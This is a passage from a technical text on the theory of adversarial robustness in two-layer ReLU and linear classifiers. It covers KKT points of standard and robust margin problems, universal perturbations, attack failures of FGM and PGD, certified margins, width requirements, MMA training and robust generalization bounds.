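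Even with trainable hidden biases, the network with one neuron per class still has a non-robust KKT point. At this point, each neuron is at its kink on the opposite class, now with slope m/(m + 2d), or about 0.11, and the input margin is again √(d/m). But the robust problem excludes this network once ε reaches √(d/m), because the network's output then falls to zero inside the training balls.

### Every KKT point

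The main theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers all KKT points, at any width and with trainable hidden biases. Let ρ be the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs. They assume that

- every input has norm √d;
- each class contains at least a fraction c of the examples;
- m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(ρ + 1)).

Under these conditions, at every KKT point of the standard problem, there is a perturbation z = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ with η > 0 that flips the predicted label of every training example. Subtracting z from a positive example brings the output to −1 or below, and adding it to a negative example brings the output to 1 or above. The norm of z is at most a constant times √(d/(c²m)).

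If the inputs are orthogonal and m is proportional to d, the perturbation's norm stays bounded as d grows, while the robust network's input margins grow like √d. Random inputs on the sphere have larger inner products, so m can only be about √d/log d. The perturbation's norm then grows like d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, which is much slower than √d.

The direction of z depends only on the training set, so one perturbation works on every example, and a single sufficiently long z also works on every network that gradient flow might reach. Researchers have observed both effects in practice and call them universal adversarial perturbations and transferability.

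The proof starts from stationarity, which expresses each neuron through the training inputs:

wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ,

where sᵢⱼ is the slope of neuron j's ReLU on example i. Take the inner product of wⱼ with Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. Each example's overlap with itself contributes d, and its overlaps with the others subtract at most mρ in total. The bound on m makes d − mρ positive, so the inner product has the same sign as vⱼ. Subtracting z from a positive example thus never raises the input to a neuron with a positive outgoing weight, and never lowers the input to a neuron with a negative one.

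Neurons with negative outgoing weights may be inactive at first, and a small increase in the value they receive would then leave the output unchanged. But a neuron that is inactive on example i has sᵢⱼ = 0, so the value it receives there comes only from overlaps with other examples, each of size at most ρ + 1, and cannot be far below zero. A short initial part of the perturbation, with coefficient (ρ + 1)/(d − mρ), is therefore enough to bring all these neurons to their kinks or beyond. The output then falls steadily, at a rate that is bounded below because the same neurons must produce an output of −1 on the negative examples.

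It remains to show that the output starts at exactly 1, so that lowering it by 2 is enough. Suppose some example had a larger output than its constraint requires. By complementary slackness, its multiplier would be zero, so its output would come entirely from overlaps with other examples. Because these overlaps are small, at least one other example would need a large coefficient in the neurons' weights. On that example, the coefficient is multiplied by ‖x‖² + 1 = d + 1, which would push the output above 1 and make its multiplier zero too. Its coefficient would then be zero, contradicting that it is large.

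The theorem's constants are large. For orthogonal inputs with d = 10,000, m = 2,500 and balanced classes, the choice of η in the proof gives a perturbation of norm 9.5, but a norm of 4 is enough to bring the output of the network with one neuron per class to −1. The simplified bound at the end of the proof, 18√2·√d/(c√m), gives 102, which is more than the norm of the inputs. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for showing how the perturbation scales with d and m.

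### More examples than dimensions

The bound on m is restrictive, since even a dataset of orthogonal inputs can have at most about a third as many examples as dimensions. Vardi and colleagues relax it by noting that only tight examples appear in the formulas for the weights. The theorem therefore holds for a dataset of any size if the tight examples alone satisfy its assumptions, with m counting only these. The guaranteed perturbation changes the predicted labels of the tight examples but may not change the others. One usually cannot tell before training which examples will be tight, so it is hard to know whether this version will apply.

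Their experiments included training sets much larger than the bound allows. They drew inputs uniformly from the sphere in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, assigned labels at random, and trained two-layer networks of width 1,000 on m = d^α examples, with α between 0.5 and 1.5. In 1,000 dimensions, m ranges from about 32, roughly the size the theorem covers, to about 31,600. They raised the step size by 10 percent every 100 iterations and stopped when the exponential loss was below 10⁻³⁰.

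Vardi and colleagues counted an example as nearly tight if its signed output was within 10 percent of the smallest, and at least 92 percent of the training examples were. In every case, one perturbation in the direction of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, summed over the nearly tight examples, flipped all of them and was much shorter than √d. With m = d, changing the width from 100 to 8,000 barely changed the perturbation's length. However, uniformly random inputs are spread out, and clustered data can behave differently.

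### Inputs in a low-dimensional subspace

A network trained for a finite time can have another weakness, which its KKT point does not share. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) study training sets of any size that lie in a linear subspace with R directions orthogonal to it. Real images roughly fit this description. In MNIST, 86 principal components capture 90 percent of the variance across 784 pixels, and in CIFAR-10, 98 components capture 90 percent of the variance across 3,072 values.

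When the training data lie in a linear subspace and only the incoming weights of a two-layer ReLU network are trained, each gradient step changes these weights by a combination of training inputs. The parts of the weights orthogonal to the subspace therefore keep their random initial values. Those parts do not affect the output on the training data, but an attacker can exploit them by perturbing the input in orthogonal directions.

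With the usual initial variance of 1/d per weight, Melamed and colleagues show that a perturbation orthogonal to the data flips the label of an input x₀ in the subspace, with high probability, and has norm at most

8√2 · |f(x₀)| · (width/A) · √(d/R).

Here A is the number of neurons that are active on x₀ and whose outgoing weights oppose its predicted label. If R is a fixed fraction of the dimension and A is a fixed fraction of the width, the norm is a constant times |f(x₀)|. After a number of steps polynomial in d, the output on examples at the margin is only a power of log d, which is much less than the input norm √d. The same direction works, up to sign, for every x₀ in the subspace.

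The constant can still be large. The bound is 64 times the output if half the directions are orthogonal to the data and a quarter of the neurons count toward A. The theorem also requires R ≥ 32(width − 1) log(width² · d), which in 10,000 dimensions allows only about 20 hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their proof technique.

At a KKT point, the incoming weights are combinations of training inputs, so they lie in the subspace spanned by those inputs, and perturbations orthogonal to it have no effect. Gradient flow approaches that state slowly. The initial weights never disappear and become negligible only as the trained part grows. This growth also makes the outputs larger, so a longer perturbation is needed to change the prediction.

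Starting with smaller weights has the same effect much sooner. With an initial variance of about 1/d² instead of 1/d, the output's gradient in the orthogonal directions is at most 1/√d, which corresponds to perturbations on the scale of √d. An ℓ₂ penalty on the weights also works because it shrinks the untrained parts by a constant factor at every step.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in three-layer networks, using MNIST images projected to 32 dimensions and random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions. The distance to the decision boundary grew for unrestricted attacks and for attacks orthogonal to the data subspace. It barely changed for attacks within the subspace, which contains the perturbation Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

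### Clustered data

Training examples are rarely nearly orthogonal when they outnumber the dimensions, and a perturbation that flips the network's predictions on training examples might not flip its predictions on new ones. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) addresses both points by assuming that cluster centers, rather than individual examples, are nearly orthogonal.

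Their data come from k equally likely clusters. Each center μⱼ has norm √d, each cluster has a single label, and each input is a center plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 per coordinate. They also assume

k(max |μᵢ·μⱼ| + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10,

where the maximum is over pairs of different centers. The training set needs at least k ln²d examples, so that it very probably includes every cluster, and it may be far larger than d.

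Frei and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the training set,

- every KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network classifies new examples correctly, except for a small fraction;
- a robust network exists, with one neuron per cluster, on which a new example typically needs a perturbation larger than √d/8 to change the label;
- at every KKT point, one perturbation built from Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ, where yⱼ is the label of cluster j, flips almost all new examples. Its norm is at most a constant times √(d/(c²k)), where c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters.

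The same KKT conditions thus guarantee both good accuracy and poor robustness on new data. With σ = 1 and √d clusters (up to logarithmic factors), the perturbation again grows like d^(1/4).

A linear classifier with the weight vector Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ/d illustrates the result. Its output on a typical example has constant size, but its gradient has norm about √(k/d) because the weight vector includes all k centers. A perturbation of norm about √(d/k) is therefore enough to flip the sign of the output. The KKT points are not linear, but Frei and colleagues prove that they are also sensitive to perturbations in the directions of all the clusters.

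A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, is much more robust than the trained network when clusters are tight. If σ = 1/√d, inputs from the same cluster lie within a constant distance of each other, while different clusters are about √d apart. An attacker then needs a perturbation on the scale of √d to fool the nearest-neighbour classifier but a much smaller one to fool the network, so the network's fragility does not come from the data.

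The assumption on k is restrictive. With exactly orthogonal centers, σ = 1/√d and d = 10,000, it allows at most 26 clusters. With σ = 1, even two clusters need more than 1.4 million dimensions. The assumption also makes the data almost perfectly linearly separable. However, Frei and colleagues conjecture that the results hold for many more clusters than it allows.

### Feature averaging

A theorem about every KKT point does not show which one training reaches, and training may take far longer than any real run to converge to it. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead analyzes gradient descent over a finite number of steps. The clusters have exactly orthogonal centers and σ = 1. The network has two layers with fixed outgoing weights and starts from very small random weights and biases.

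They prove that, after a number of steps inversely proportional to the step size, every neuron with a positive outgoing weight has incoming weights close to

a · Σⱼ μⱼ/d,

where the sum runs over the positive clusters and a is a positive number that is nearly the same for all neurons. The other neurons do the same with the negative clusters, and all biases stay small. The network is nearly perfect on clean data, but its accuracy under attack is close to zero at a radius of order √(d/k). Li and colleagues call this feature averaging. The result is essentially the earlier network with one neuron per class, with cluster centers in place of training examples.

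For balanced, orthogonal clusters, the averaged network's decision boundary is √(d/k) from each center. The largest possible distance is √(d/2), half the gap between two centers. This is larger by a factor of √(k/2), which is only about 2.2 for ten clusters but about 22 for a thousand.

The theorem requires d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, but averaging appears in much smaller problems. In an experiment with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples, each neuron's weights were about equally correlated with all five centers of its own class. Li and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 after merging its ten classes into two. There, they trained only the last two layers on top of a pretrained network and used the average internal representation of each original class as its center.

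Changing the labels removes the averaging. Li and colleagues prove that when the network must predict which of the k clusters an input belongs to, gradient descent aligns each neuron with a single center. Adding the predicted probabilities for the positive clusters and subtracting those for the negative ones gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations on the scale of √d. This robustness also depends on which solution gradient descent selects, since Li and colleagues construct another network that predicts the clusters with almost zero loss but is fragile at radius √(d/k), up to a constant.

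They also trained ResNet18, a residual network with 18 layers, from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As the attack radius grew, networks trained with ten labels kept higher accuracy on the two-class task than networks trained with two labels. The attack was PGD, so the measured accuracies are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

### Polynomial ReLU networks

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the two-class labels but change the activation function. They show that on clustered data like Frei and colleagues', gradient flow leads a two-layer network with a polynomial ReLU activation to a solution that generalizes well and resists attacks. They do this by analysing how the neurons align with the data during training.

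A polynomial ReLU neuron raises the ReLU's output to a power p. In the form

v σ(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1),

the network is still homogeneous of order 2, and p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU network.

The orthogonal dataset shows why the power matters. Suppose each neuron's incoming weights are proportional to the sum of g inputs with the same label, and each input belongs to one neuron. With outputs of size 1 on every example and balanced weights, a short calculation gives

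‖θ‖² = 2m · g^(p/2 − 1) / d^(p/2).

For p = 1 the exponent of g is −1/2, so larger groups make θ shorter, and the network that averages each whole class has the largest parameter margin. For p above 2 the exponent is positive, so the shortest θ has one neuron per example. The table again uses d = 10,000 and m = 2,500.

| Power p | ‖θ‖², one neuron per class | ‖θ‖², one neuron per example | Input margin, one neuron per class | Input margin, one neuron per example |
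|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 50 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 70.7 |
| 3 | 0.177 | 0.005 | 2 | 70.7 |

With one neuron per class, the power p does not move the decision boundary, because raising both neurons' outputs to the same power does not change which is larger. With one neuron per example and p ≥ 2, an attacker gains nothing by slightly activating many opposing neurons, since small activations nearly vanish when raised to the power p. The best attack moves straight toward one example of the other class and succeeds halfway, at a distance of √(d/2) = 70.7, which is the largest input margin any classifier can have on these data.

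The power p also affects the start of training. When the initial weights are small, all outputs are near zero and every example has about the same loss weight. A neuron with a positive outgoing weight and unit direction u then turns to increase Σᵢ yᵢσ(u·xᵢ)^p. For p = 1, this sum is largest when u points toward the average of the positive inputs. For p above 2, it is largest when u points toward a single positive input, and the average is an unstable direction, so a small disturbance makes the neuron turn away from it.

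The difference between the robust and fragile outcomes here therefore comes from the activation function, since the data, labels, loss and order of homogeneity can all be the same. But the positive result depends more on the path of training than the negative results do, because the theorems of Vardi and Frei cover every KKT point. On the orthogonal dataset with p = 3, the network with one neuron per class is still a KKT point but has an input margin of only 2, so the KKT conditions alone cannot guarantee robustness for polynomial ReLU networks.

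Min and Vidal also conjectured that ordinary ReLU networks, trained by gradient flow from small initial weights, converge to the averaged network. Li and colleagues report that experiments on synthetic data supported the conjecture. They prove it for gradient descent with fixed outgoing weights, whereas in Min and Vidal's setting training also adjusts those weights.

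## What does a KKT point of the robust problem guarantee on the training data?

The robust problem requires a signed output of at least 1 at every point within radius ε of every training example. Ordinary training requires the network to be correct only at the examples, so the decision boundary can pass close to them. A KKT point of the robust problem must satisfy the robust constraints as well as the stationarity condition, and most of its robustness guarantees on the training data follow from the constraints alone.

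### What the constraints guarantee

If θ is feasible, the signed output is positive throughout the ε-ball around each training example, so no perturbation of norm ε or less changes the example's predicted label, and every input margin is larger than ε. This argument doesn't use stationarity, and it holds for any architecture.

The convergence theorem for exact attacks assumes nearly the same guarantee. It applies from a time t₀ when the summed robust loss is below 1, which means the network already withstands every attack of radius ε on its training set. Gradient flow with an exact attack never raises the robust loss, so the network stays robust to these attacks after t₀. Someone who wanted only robustness within ε on the training data could therefore stop training at t₀.

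Reaching a low robust training loss is the hard part. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) proves that gradient descent brings the robust training loss of a sufficiently wide two-layer network below any chosen level, with probability 0.99. The required width depends on the dataset and the perturbations. For two-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian starting weights, *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that a width and a number of steps polynomial in d and in n divided by the target loss are enough. An earlier result, for squared ReLU activations, required a width exponential in d. A network that reaches a low enough exponential or logistic loss in this way is a valid starting point for the convergence theorem, provided the attack is exact.

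### Attacks that miss the worst point

With FGM, FGSM or PGD, the constraints cover only the points the attack finds. The guarantee in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* also covers only robustness "under a given attack algorithm", and the theorem of Lv (also spelled Lyu) and Zhu concerns the margin on the adversarial examples their attacks produce.

The missing points may never appear. Take the earlier dataset of m = 2,500 orthogonal inputs in d = 10,000 dimensions and the fragile network with one neuron per class. The first neuron's weights point along P, the sum of the positive inputs, and the second's along N, the sum of the negative ones. A perturbation of norm 2 in the direction N − P brings the output on a positive example to zero. However, the second neuron's pre-activation on that example is exactly 0, where software usually sets the ReLU's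 slope to 0. The input gradient then points along P alone, so FGM moves the input against P and never activates the second neuron. In that direction the output reaches zero only at a distance of √(2d/m) = 2.83. At ε = 2.5, FGM leaves 12 percent of the clean output, while a perturbation of the same norm along N − P makes the output negative.

Training on these FGM examples doesn't remove the network's vulnerability. The perturbed positive inputs still sum to a multiple of P, and the perturbed negative inputs to a multiple of N. If the two layers start balanced, every update increases the norm of θ without changing its direction. The loss on the FGM examples tends to zero, and θ points in the direction of a KKT point of the standard problem on those examples. Yet an attacker can flip the predicted label of every training example with perturbations of radius 2.5.

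This failure depends on inputs that lie exactly on a kink, and a small random change in the weights would let FGM find the opposing neuron on many examples. PGD fails in the same way if it starts at the clean input. From a random start, it finds the right direction only if that start activates the opposing neuron, which happens with probability one half. The probability that ten independent starts all miss is about 0.1 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives this kind of miss as the reason for using several random starts, since one failed attack is not evidence of robustness.

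### How far beyond ε does the guarantee reach?

With an exact attack, a positive robust parameter margin guarantees slightly more than ε. Call this margin γ, and consider a ReLU network without biases whose L weight matrices are W₁, …, W_L. Its output changes by at most ‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖ per unit of Euclidean distance in the input. The squared norms of the layers add up to ‖θ‖², so the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

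‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖ ≤ (‖θ‖/√L)^L = ‖θ‖^L / L^(L/2).

Now let x′ be any input that the network labels differently from a training example x. The straight path from x to x′ leaves the ball at distance ε, where the signed output is still at least γ‖θ‖^L. The rest of the path has to bring it down to zero, which takes a distance of at least L^(L/2) γ. Therefore

input margin ≥ ε + L^(L/2) γ.

First-layer biases don't affect this bound because they don't change how fast the output varies with the input. For the two-layer network A in the first table, the certified distance rises from 0.5 without an attack to 0.5 + 2 · 0.125 = 0.75 at ε = 0.5, which is below the true distance of 1.

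Training after t₀ can help by increasing the surplus over ε. Let S₀ be the summed robust loss at t₀ and θ₀ the parameters. The smoothed robust margin never decreases, so the limit has a surplus of at least L^(L/2) log(1/S₀)/‖θ₀‖^L. Lyu and Li reported a similar effect in ordinary training, where training for longer noticeably improved robustness to Euclidean attacks.

Stationarity makes the certificate slightly tighter. In a network without biases, taking the inner product of the stationarity condition with each layer's weights shows that every ‖W_ℓ‖² equals the sum of the multipliers. The layers therefore have equal norms, and the AM-GM inequality becomes an equality. The surplus is the sum of the multipliers, raised to the power −L/2, so it is small when the multipliers are large.

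At a poor KKT point the surplus can be close to zero. For every ε below 1/4, the earlier ReLU example with inputs (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4) has a KKT point with one vertical neuron and a robust parameter margin of (1/4 − ε)/2. The surplus there is exactly 1/4 − ε, so increasing the radius ε reduces the surplus by the same amount.

| ε | Certified margin, KKT point | True input margin, KKT point | Certified margin, global optimum | True input margin, global optimum |
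|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.515 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.565 | 1.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.615 | 1.03 |

Adversarial training with ε = 0.2 ends with the same classifier as ordinary training when it starts from a point that leads to this solution. Its guarantee holds, but ordinary training on these data would also have met it.

### Ordinary and adversarial training on the same data

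On the orthogonal dataset, the constraints exclude the network that ordinary training finds, with one neuron per class, once ε reaches 2. The robust network of Vardi and colleagues, with one neuron per example and negative biases, keeps a signed output of at least 1/2 at every distance up to about 25. Doubling its outgoing weights raises this to 1, which makes the network feasible.

Choosing the biases to suit ε extends the range. Let every neuron have an outgoing weight of size v, an incoming weight vector of norm A in the direction of its own example, and a bias of −τA. An attacker who activates k opposing neurons has to spread the perturbation over k + 1 orthogonal directions and overcome the bias of each opposing neuron. The signed output is therefore at least

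vA(√d − τ + kτ − ε√(k + 1)).

With τ = ε/(2√2), the minimum over k is vA(√d − √2 ε), reached at k = 1. This minimum is positive for every ε below √(d/2) = 70.7, which is half the distance between two inputs. No classifier can be robust at a larger ε.

When ε = 10, no perturbation of norm 10 flips any label at a KKT point of the robust problem. But the calculation in the proof of Vardi and colleagues shows that at every KKT point of the standard problem, a perturbation of norm 9.5 flips all 2,500 labels. The two problems therefore share no KKT points on these data, whatever the width of the network. If adversarial training with an exact attack gets its loss below the threshold, it ends with a more robust network than ordinary training can reach in the limit.

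The certificate shows almost none of this robustness. For the network with τ = ε/(2√2) and ε = 10, scaled to the smallest norm that meets the constraints, ‖θ‖² is 214 and the certified surplus is 2/214, or about 0.009. The certificate is loose mostly because it adds up the squared weights of 2,500 neurons that point in different directions. Replacing the norm of the weight matrix with its largest singular value, the most the matrix can stretch any input, raises the surplus to 1.7. The true input margin is about 36. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a loose certificate can fail to prove robustness that a model has, as happens here.

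### Can a solution fail just beyond ε?

The impossibility proof for ordinary training doesn't apply directly to the robust problem, because it relies on the weights being combinations of nearly orthogonal training inputs. In the robust problem, the weights are combinations of worst perturbed inputs, which need not be nearly orthogonal. At ε = 10, points from two different balls can have an inner product of about 2,000, and the theorem's bound on m would then allow only one example. The conclusion would also have to change, since no perturbation shorter than ε can flip the label. An adapted theorem would have to start at the worst perturbed point and show that a short further step flips the label.

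No published theorem seems to prove a guarantee of this kind for the robust problem or rule one out. The ReLU example above shows that a KKT point can fail at perturbations just larger than ε when ε is just under 1/4. For the orthogonal data, the width of the first layer limits robustness.

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, study this limit for networks that must output the exact label throughout every ball. They construct a dataset on which the first hidden layer needs at least ρ² min(n − 1, d) neurons, where the robustness ratio ρ is the radius divided by half the smallest distance between differently labelled examples. Their proof uses the directions orthogonal to all of the first layer's weight vectors, which that layer cannot detect. If an attacker can move two differently labelled examples until they differ only in such a direction, every later layer receives the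 same values for both.

The same idea works on the orthogonal data. Suppose the first layer has k neurons, and let Π be the projection onto the span of their incoming weights. For a positive example xᵢ and a negative example xⱼ, let z = Π(xᵢ − xⱼ). The points xᵢ − z/2 and xⱼ + z/2 differ only by a vector that the first layer cannot detect, so the network gives both the same output, and at least one of them gets the wrong label. The smallest input margin is therefore at most ‖z‖/2 for every such pair. Averaging over all pairs gives

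average of ‖z‖² = (2/m) Σᵢ ‖Πxᵢ‖² − (8/m²) ΠP·ΠN ≤ 2dk/m + 2d/m.

The first term has this bound because the inputs are orthogonal and Π has rank at most k. The second term has its bound because P − N has squared norm md. The smallest input margin is therefore at most √(d(k + 1)/(2m)), which here is √(2(k + 1)).

If each class is divided into equal groups, a network with one neuron per group, each with a suitable negative bias, nearly attains this limit. Its smallest input margin is √(2k).

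| Neurons in the first layer | Input margin of the grouped network | Upper limit for any network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| 500 | 31.6 | 31.7 |
| 2,500 | 70.7 | 70.7 |

At ε = 10, a network needs at least 49 neurons, and 52 are enough if no group has more than 49 examples. In that case, the robust problem for 52 neurons has a solution, which is also a KKT point. At least one training example has an input margin of at most √106 ≈ 10.3 at this solution.

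That KKT point also exists in much wider networks. Adding 2,448 neurons with zero weights and biases to the 52-neuron solution preserves the KKT conditions, because in a two-layer network the gradient with respect to each new parameter is zero when the neuron's other parameters are zero. A network with 2,500 neurons, which could have input margins of 70.7, thus has a KKT point of the robust problem that fails under a perturbation of size 10.3. Even in a wide network, then, the KKT conditions alone cannot guarantee margins much larger than ε. This is a derivation, not a published result, and it doesn't show how often training ends at such a point. Gradient flow keeps neurons at zero only if they start there, and under ordinary random initialization they don't.

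### Networks too narrow for the balls

With fewer than 49 neurons, the robust problem at ε = 10 has no feasible point. The exact robust loss then never falls below 1, and the convergence theorem gives no guarantee about where training goes. This failure can go unnoticed with an approximate attack, because a narrow network may still correctly classify every point the attack finds.

Network size matters less when the balls are small compared with the gaps between classes. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) shows that a deep network can label all the balls with a width that grows only like log n. According to Kim and colleagues, that construction needs a robustness ratio ρ of at most about 1/√d, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.7 on the orthogonal data. They also show that when ρ is below 1/(5n√d), robust fitting takes no more parameters than ordinary fitting, up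 to logarithmic factors. Larger balls require more parameters, and when ρ is above 1/(5√d), their construction uses about nd²ρ⁴.

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) gives an earlier construction with a width of about nd, for radii below a quarter of the gap between the classes. It suggests that if this much width were necessary, that would help explain why wider networks benefit more from adversarial training. Kim and colleagues' construction needs much less width, about d times the square of the ratio, and their lower bound shows that this is close to optimal when there are more examples than dimensions. All of these results are about which networks exist, and training may not find them.

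### Attacks in another norm

The guarantee is for the norm used in training. Training against ℓ∞ attacks of radius ε also guarantees a Euclidean input margin above ε, because the ℓ∞ ball is a cube that contains the Euclidean ball of the same radius. Training against Euclidean attacks of radius ε guarantees an ℓ∞ margin of only ε/√d, because the cube's corners lie √d times its ℓ∞ radius from the center, so no larger cube fits inside the Euclidean ball.

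The difference is large for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a common ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, or 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network's Euclidean radius of robustness must be at least 1.74 to cover that ℓ∞ ball. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* uses the same containment in its proofs, enclosing the balls of other norms in disjoint Euclidean balls and then labelling the Euclidean balls.

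Kim and colleagues also prove that for ℓ∞ attacks with a robustness ratio above 1/2, some datasets need at least min(n − 1, d) neurons in the first layer. For Euclidean attacks, their lower bound at a ratio of 1/2 is a quarter of that.

### The choice of ε

On the orthogonal data, the fragile network with one neuron per class is feasible at ε = 1, while ε = 10 forces every input margin above 10. Adversarial training could end with a robust loss near zero at either radius, so a low robust loss means little unless the radius is also reported.

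The guarantee fails if ε is too large. Once the balls around two differently labelled examples touch, the robust loss can never fall below 1. For a linear classifier with ε above the largest possible margin, every direction has a negative robust margin, so the loss eventually grows in every direction and has its minimum at a finite θ. Margin theorems describe the limit of training as θ goes to infinity, so they don't apply in this case.

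The same radius ε applies to every example, so the closest pair of examples with opposite labels limits it for the whole dataset. If two such examples are a distance of 1 apart, ε has to stay below 0.5, even if the other examples could have margins of 50.

### Max-Margin Adversarial training

*MMA Training* avoids this limit by giving each example its own radius. It maximizes the input margins themselves, up to a ceiling d_max. Writing dᵢ(θ) for the input margin of example i, the method aims to

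minimize over θ:  Σ over correct i of max(0, d_max − dᵢ(θ)) + c · Σ over incorrect i of the ordinary loss,

where c > 0 balances the two sums. For a homogeneous network, rescaling θ doesn't change dᵢ, so the first sum cannot fall merely because the parameters grow.

Finding the margin requires a search for the shortest perturbation δ* that reaches the decision boundary, but the margin's gradient is simple. If a small change in θ raises the signed output at xᵢ + δ* by some amount, the boundary moves away from xᵢ by that amount divided by the norm of the input gradient at xᵢ + δ*. A gradient step on the loss at xᵢ + δ* is therefore enough to enlarge the margin. In network C of the first table, the boundary is at x = 0.2, where the output has slope 2.5. Raising the first hidden bias by 0.1 raises the output there by 0.1 and moves the boundary to 0.16. The positive example's margin grows from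 0.8 to 0.84, while the negative example's margin, which was larger, shrinks.

Since δ* has no formula for a deep network, the algorithm approximates it. It runs PGD with the radius it last recorded for the example, then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the label changes. When *MMA Training* used only the loss at these points, the loss became so flat around the examples that PGD had trouble finding good perturbations. The final version therefore also includes the loss on clean examples, with a weight of one third.

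*MMA Training* also explains how training with a fixed ε affects an example's margin. If ε is below the current margin, a step that lowers the example's worst loss within distance ε raises a lower bound on the margin. This case covers every example in the convergence theorem after t₀. If ε is above the margin, the step raises only an upper bound, so the margin itself can shrink. Suppose the signed output reaches 0 at distance 0.5 and −1 at distance ε = 1. An update that raises the value at distance 1 to −0.8 lowers the loss even if the margin shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4.

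In a CIFAR-10 experiment with Euclidean attacks, *MMA Training* measured the margins of 500 random training examples. After PGD training with ε = 2.5, 37.8 percent had margins below 0.05, while others had margins above 2.5. After MMA training with a ceiling of 3.0, 20.4 percent had margins below 0.05. Neither network classified all the perturbation balls correctly, so the feasibility guarantee applied to neither. The margins were measured with an attack, which can only overestimate them, so the true percentages below 0.05 may be higher.

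A large fixed radius caused a more obvious failure. With an ℓ∞ radius of 24/255, PGD training left the network with 10.9 percent accuracy on clean images, close to guessing among ten classes. Increasing the radius gradually from zero over 50 passes through the data raised accuracy to 58.4 percent. MMA training reached 84.4 percent with a maximum radius of 32/255, because each example's perturbation stopped near the current decision boundary instead of extending to the maximum radius. But MMA training has no counterpart to the theorem for exact attacks, and its search for δ* can miss the shortest perturbation, just as PGD can miss the worst one.

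## What do these KKT points say about robustness on unseen data?

The robust problem constrains the network only on the balls around the training examples, and a new example usually lies outside all of them. In the earlier dataset of orthogonal inputs of norm 100, the balls can have a radius of at most 70.7, while a random new input of the same norm is about 141 away from each training input. A network can therefore meet every constraint and still mislabel new inputs. A guarantee for new examples needs a further assumption, either that the network belongs to a limited class of functions or that the data have a particular structure.

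### A margin bound for robust classifiers

The usual way to limit a class of linear classifiers w·x is to cap a norm of w. Tsilivis and colleagues use a bound for classifiers where the ℓᵣ norm of w is at most W. The bound depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well the class can fit random labels. Each training example gets a random sign, and the complexity is the expected value of the best average agreement that any function in the class achieves with these signs. If a class can fit random signs, a good fit to the training labels is little evidence of good predictions on new data.

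Under attack, the relevant output on example i is the worst case, yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual of the attack norm (the ℓ₁ norm for ℓ∞ attacks). Let R be the Rademacher complexity of these worst-case outputs. With probability at least 1 − η over the draw of n training examples, every classifier in the class satisfies

robust test loss ≤ robust training loss + (2/ρ) R + 3√(log(2/η)/(2n)).

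The loss in this bound is 1 when the worst-case output is negative, 0 when it is at least ρ, and linear in between. The left side is therefore at least the fraction of new examples that an attacker can make the network misclassify. A solution of the robust problem has worst-case outputs of at least 1, so with ρ = 1 the training loss is zero and the bound's usefulness depends on the complexity R.

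Awasthi, Frank and Mohri proved in 2020 that

R ≤ R₀ + (εW/(2√n)) · max(d^(1/p* − 1/r), 1),

where R₀ is the complexity without an attack and the dual norm is the ℓ_p* norm. The second term arises because the attack subtracts the same amount, ε‖w‖*, from every example's output. This helps to fit random signs only when their average is negative, which contributes at most 1/(2√n). The other factor is the largest dual norm in the class. For ℓ∞ attacks it is W if the class limits the ℓ₁ norm, but √d · W if it limits the ℓ₂ norm. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

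The margin enters the bound only through W. Minimizing the norm under the robust constraints keeps W small, but W may still be too large for the bound to be useful. On n orthogonal inputs of norm √d, the maximum-margin linear classifier has a Euclidean norm of √(n/d). The complexity term is then 2 · √d · √(n/d)/√n = 2 for every n and d, which makes the bound useless because error rates never exceed 1. No bound could do better here, because the labels of orthogonal inputs can be arbitrary. A Euclidean attack with half the largest feasible radius doubles the classifier's norm and raises the term to slightly more than 4.

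For ReLU networks, a poor KKT point can have a far larger parameter norm than the optimum, as in the earlier two-neuron example, which would weaken any bound based on that norm. *Does Order Matter* (2026) also cites a result that robust generalization bounds must depend on the dimension unless one assumes additional structure.

### When training favours the wrong norm

Gradient descent favours a small ℓ₂ norm in a plain linear classifier and a small ℓ₁ norm in a diagonal network, and Tsilivis and colleagues argue that this difference can matter much more under attack than in ordinary training. They assume that some "teacher" vector w* labels every perturbed input correctly, and compare the bounds for the two norms under ℓ∞ attacks:

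- ℓ₁: (2/√n) · (max ‖xᵢ‖∞ · ‖w*‖₁ · √(2 log 2d) + ε‖w*‖₁)
- ℓ₂: (2/√n) · (max ‖xᵢ‖₂ · ‖w*‖₂ + ε√d · ‖w*‖₂)

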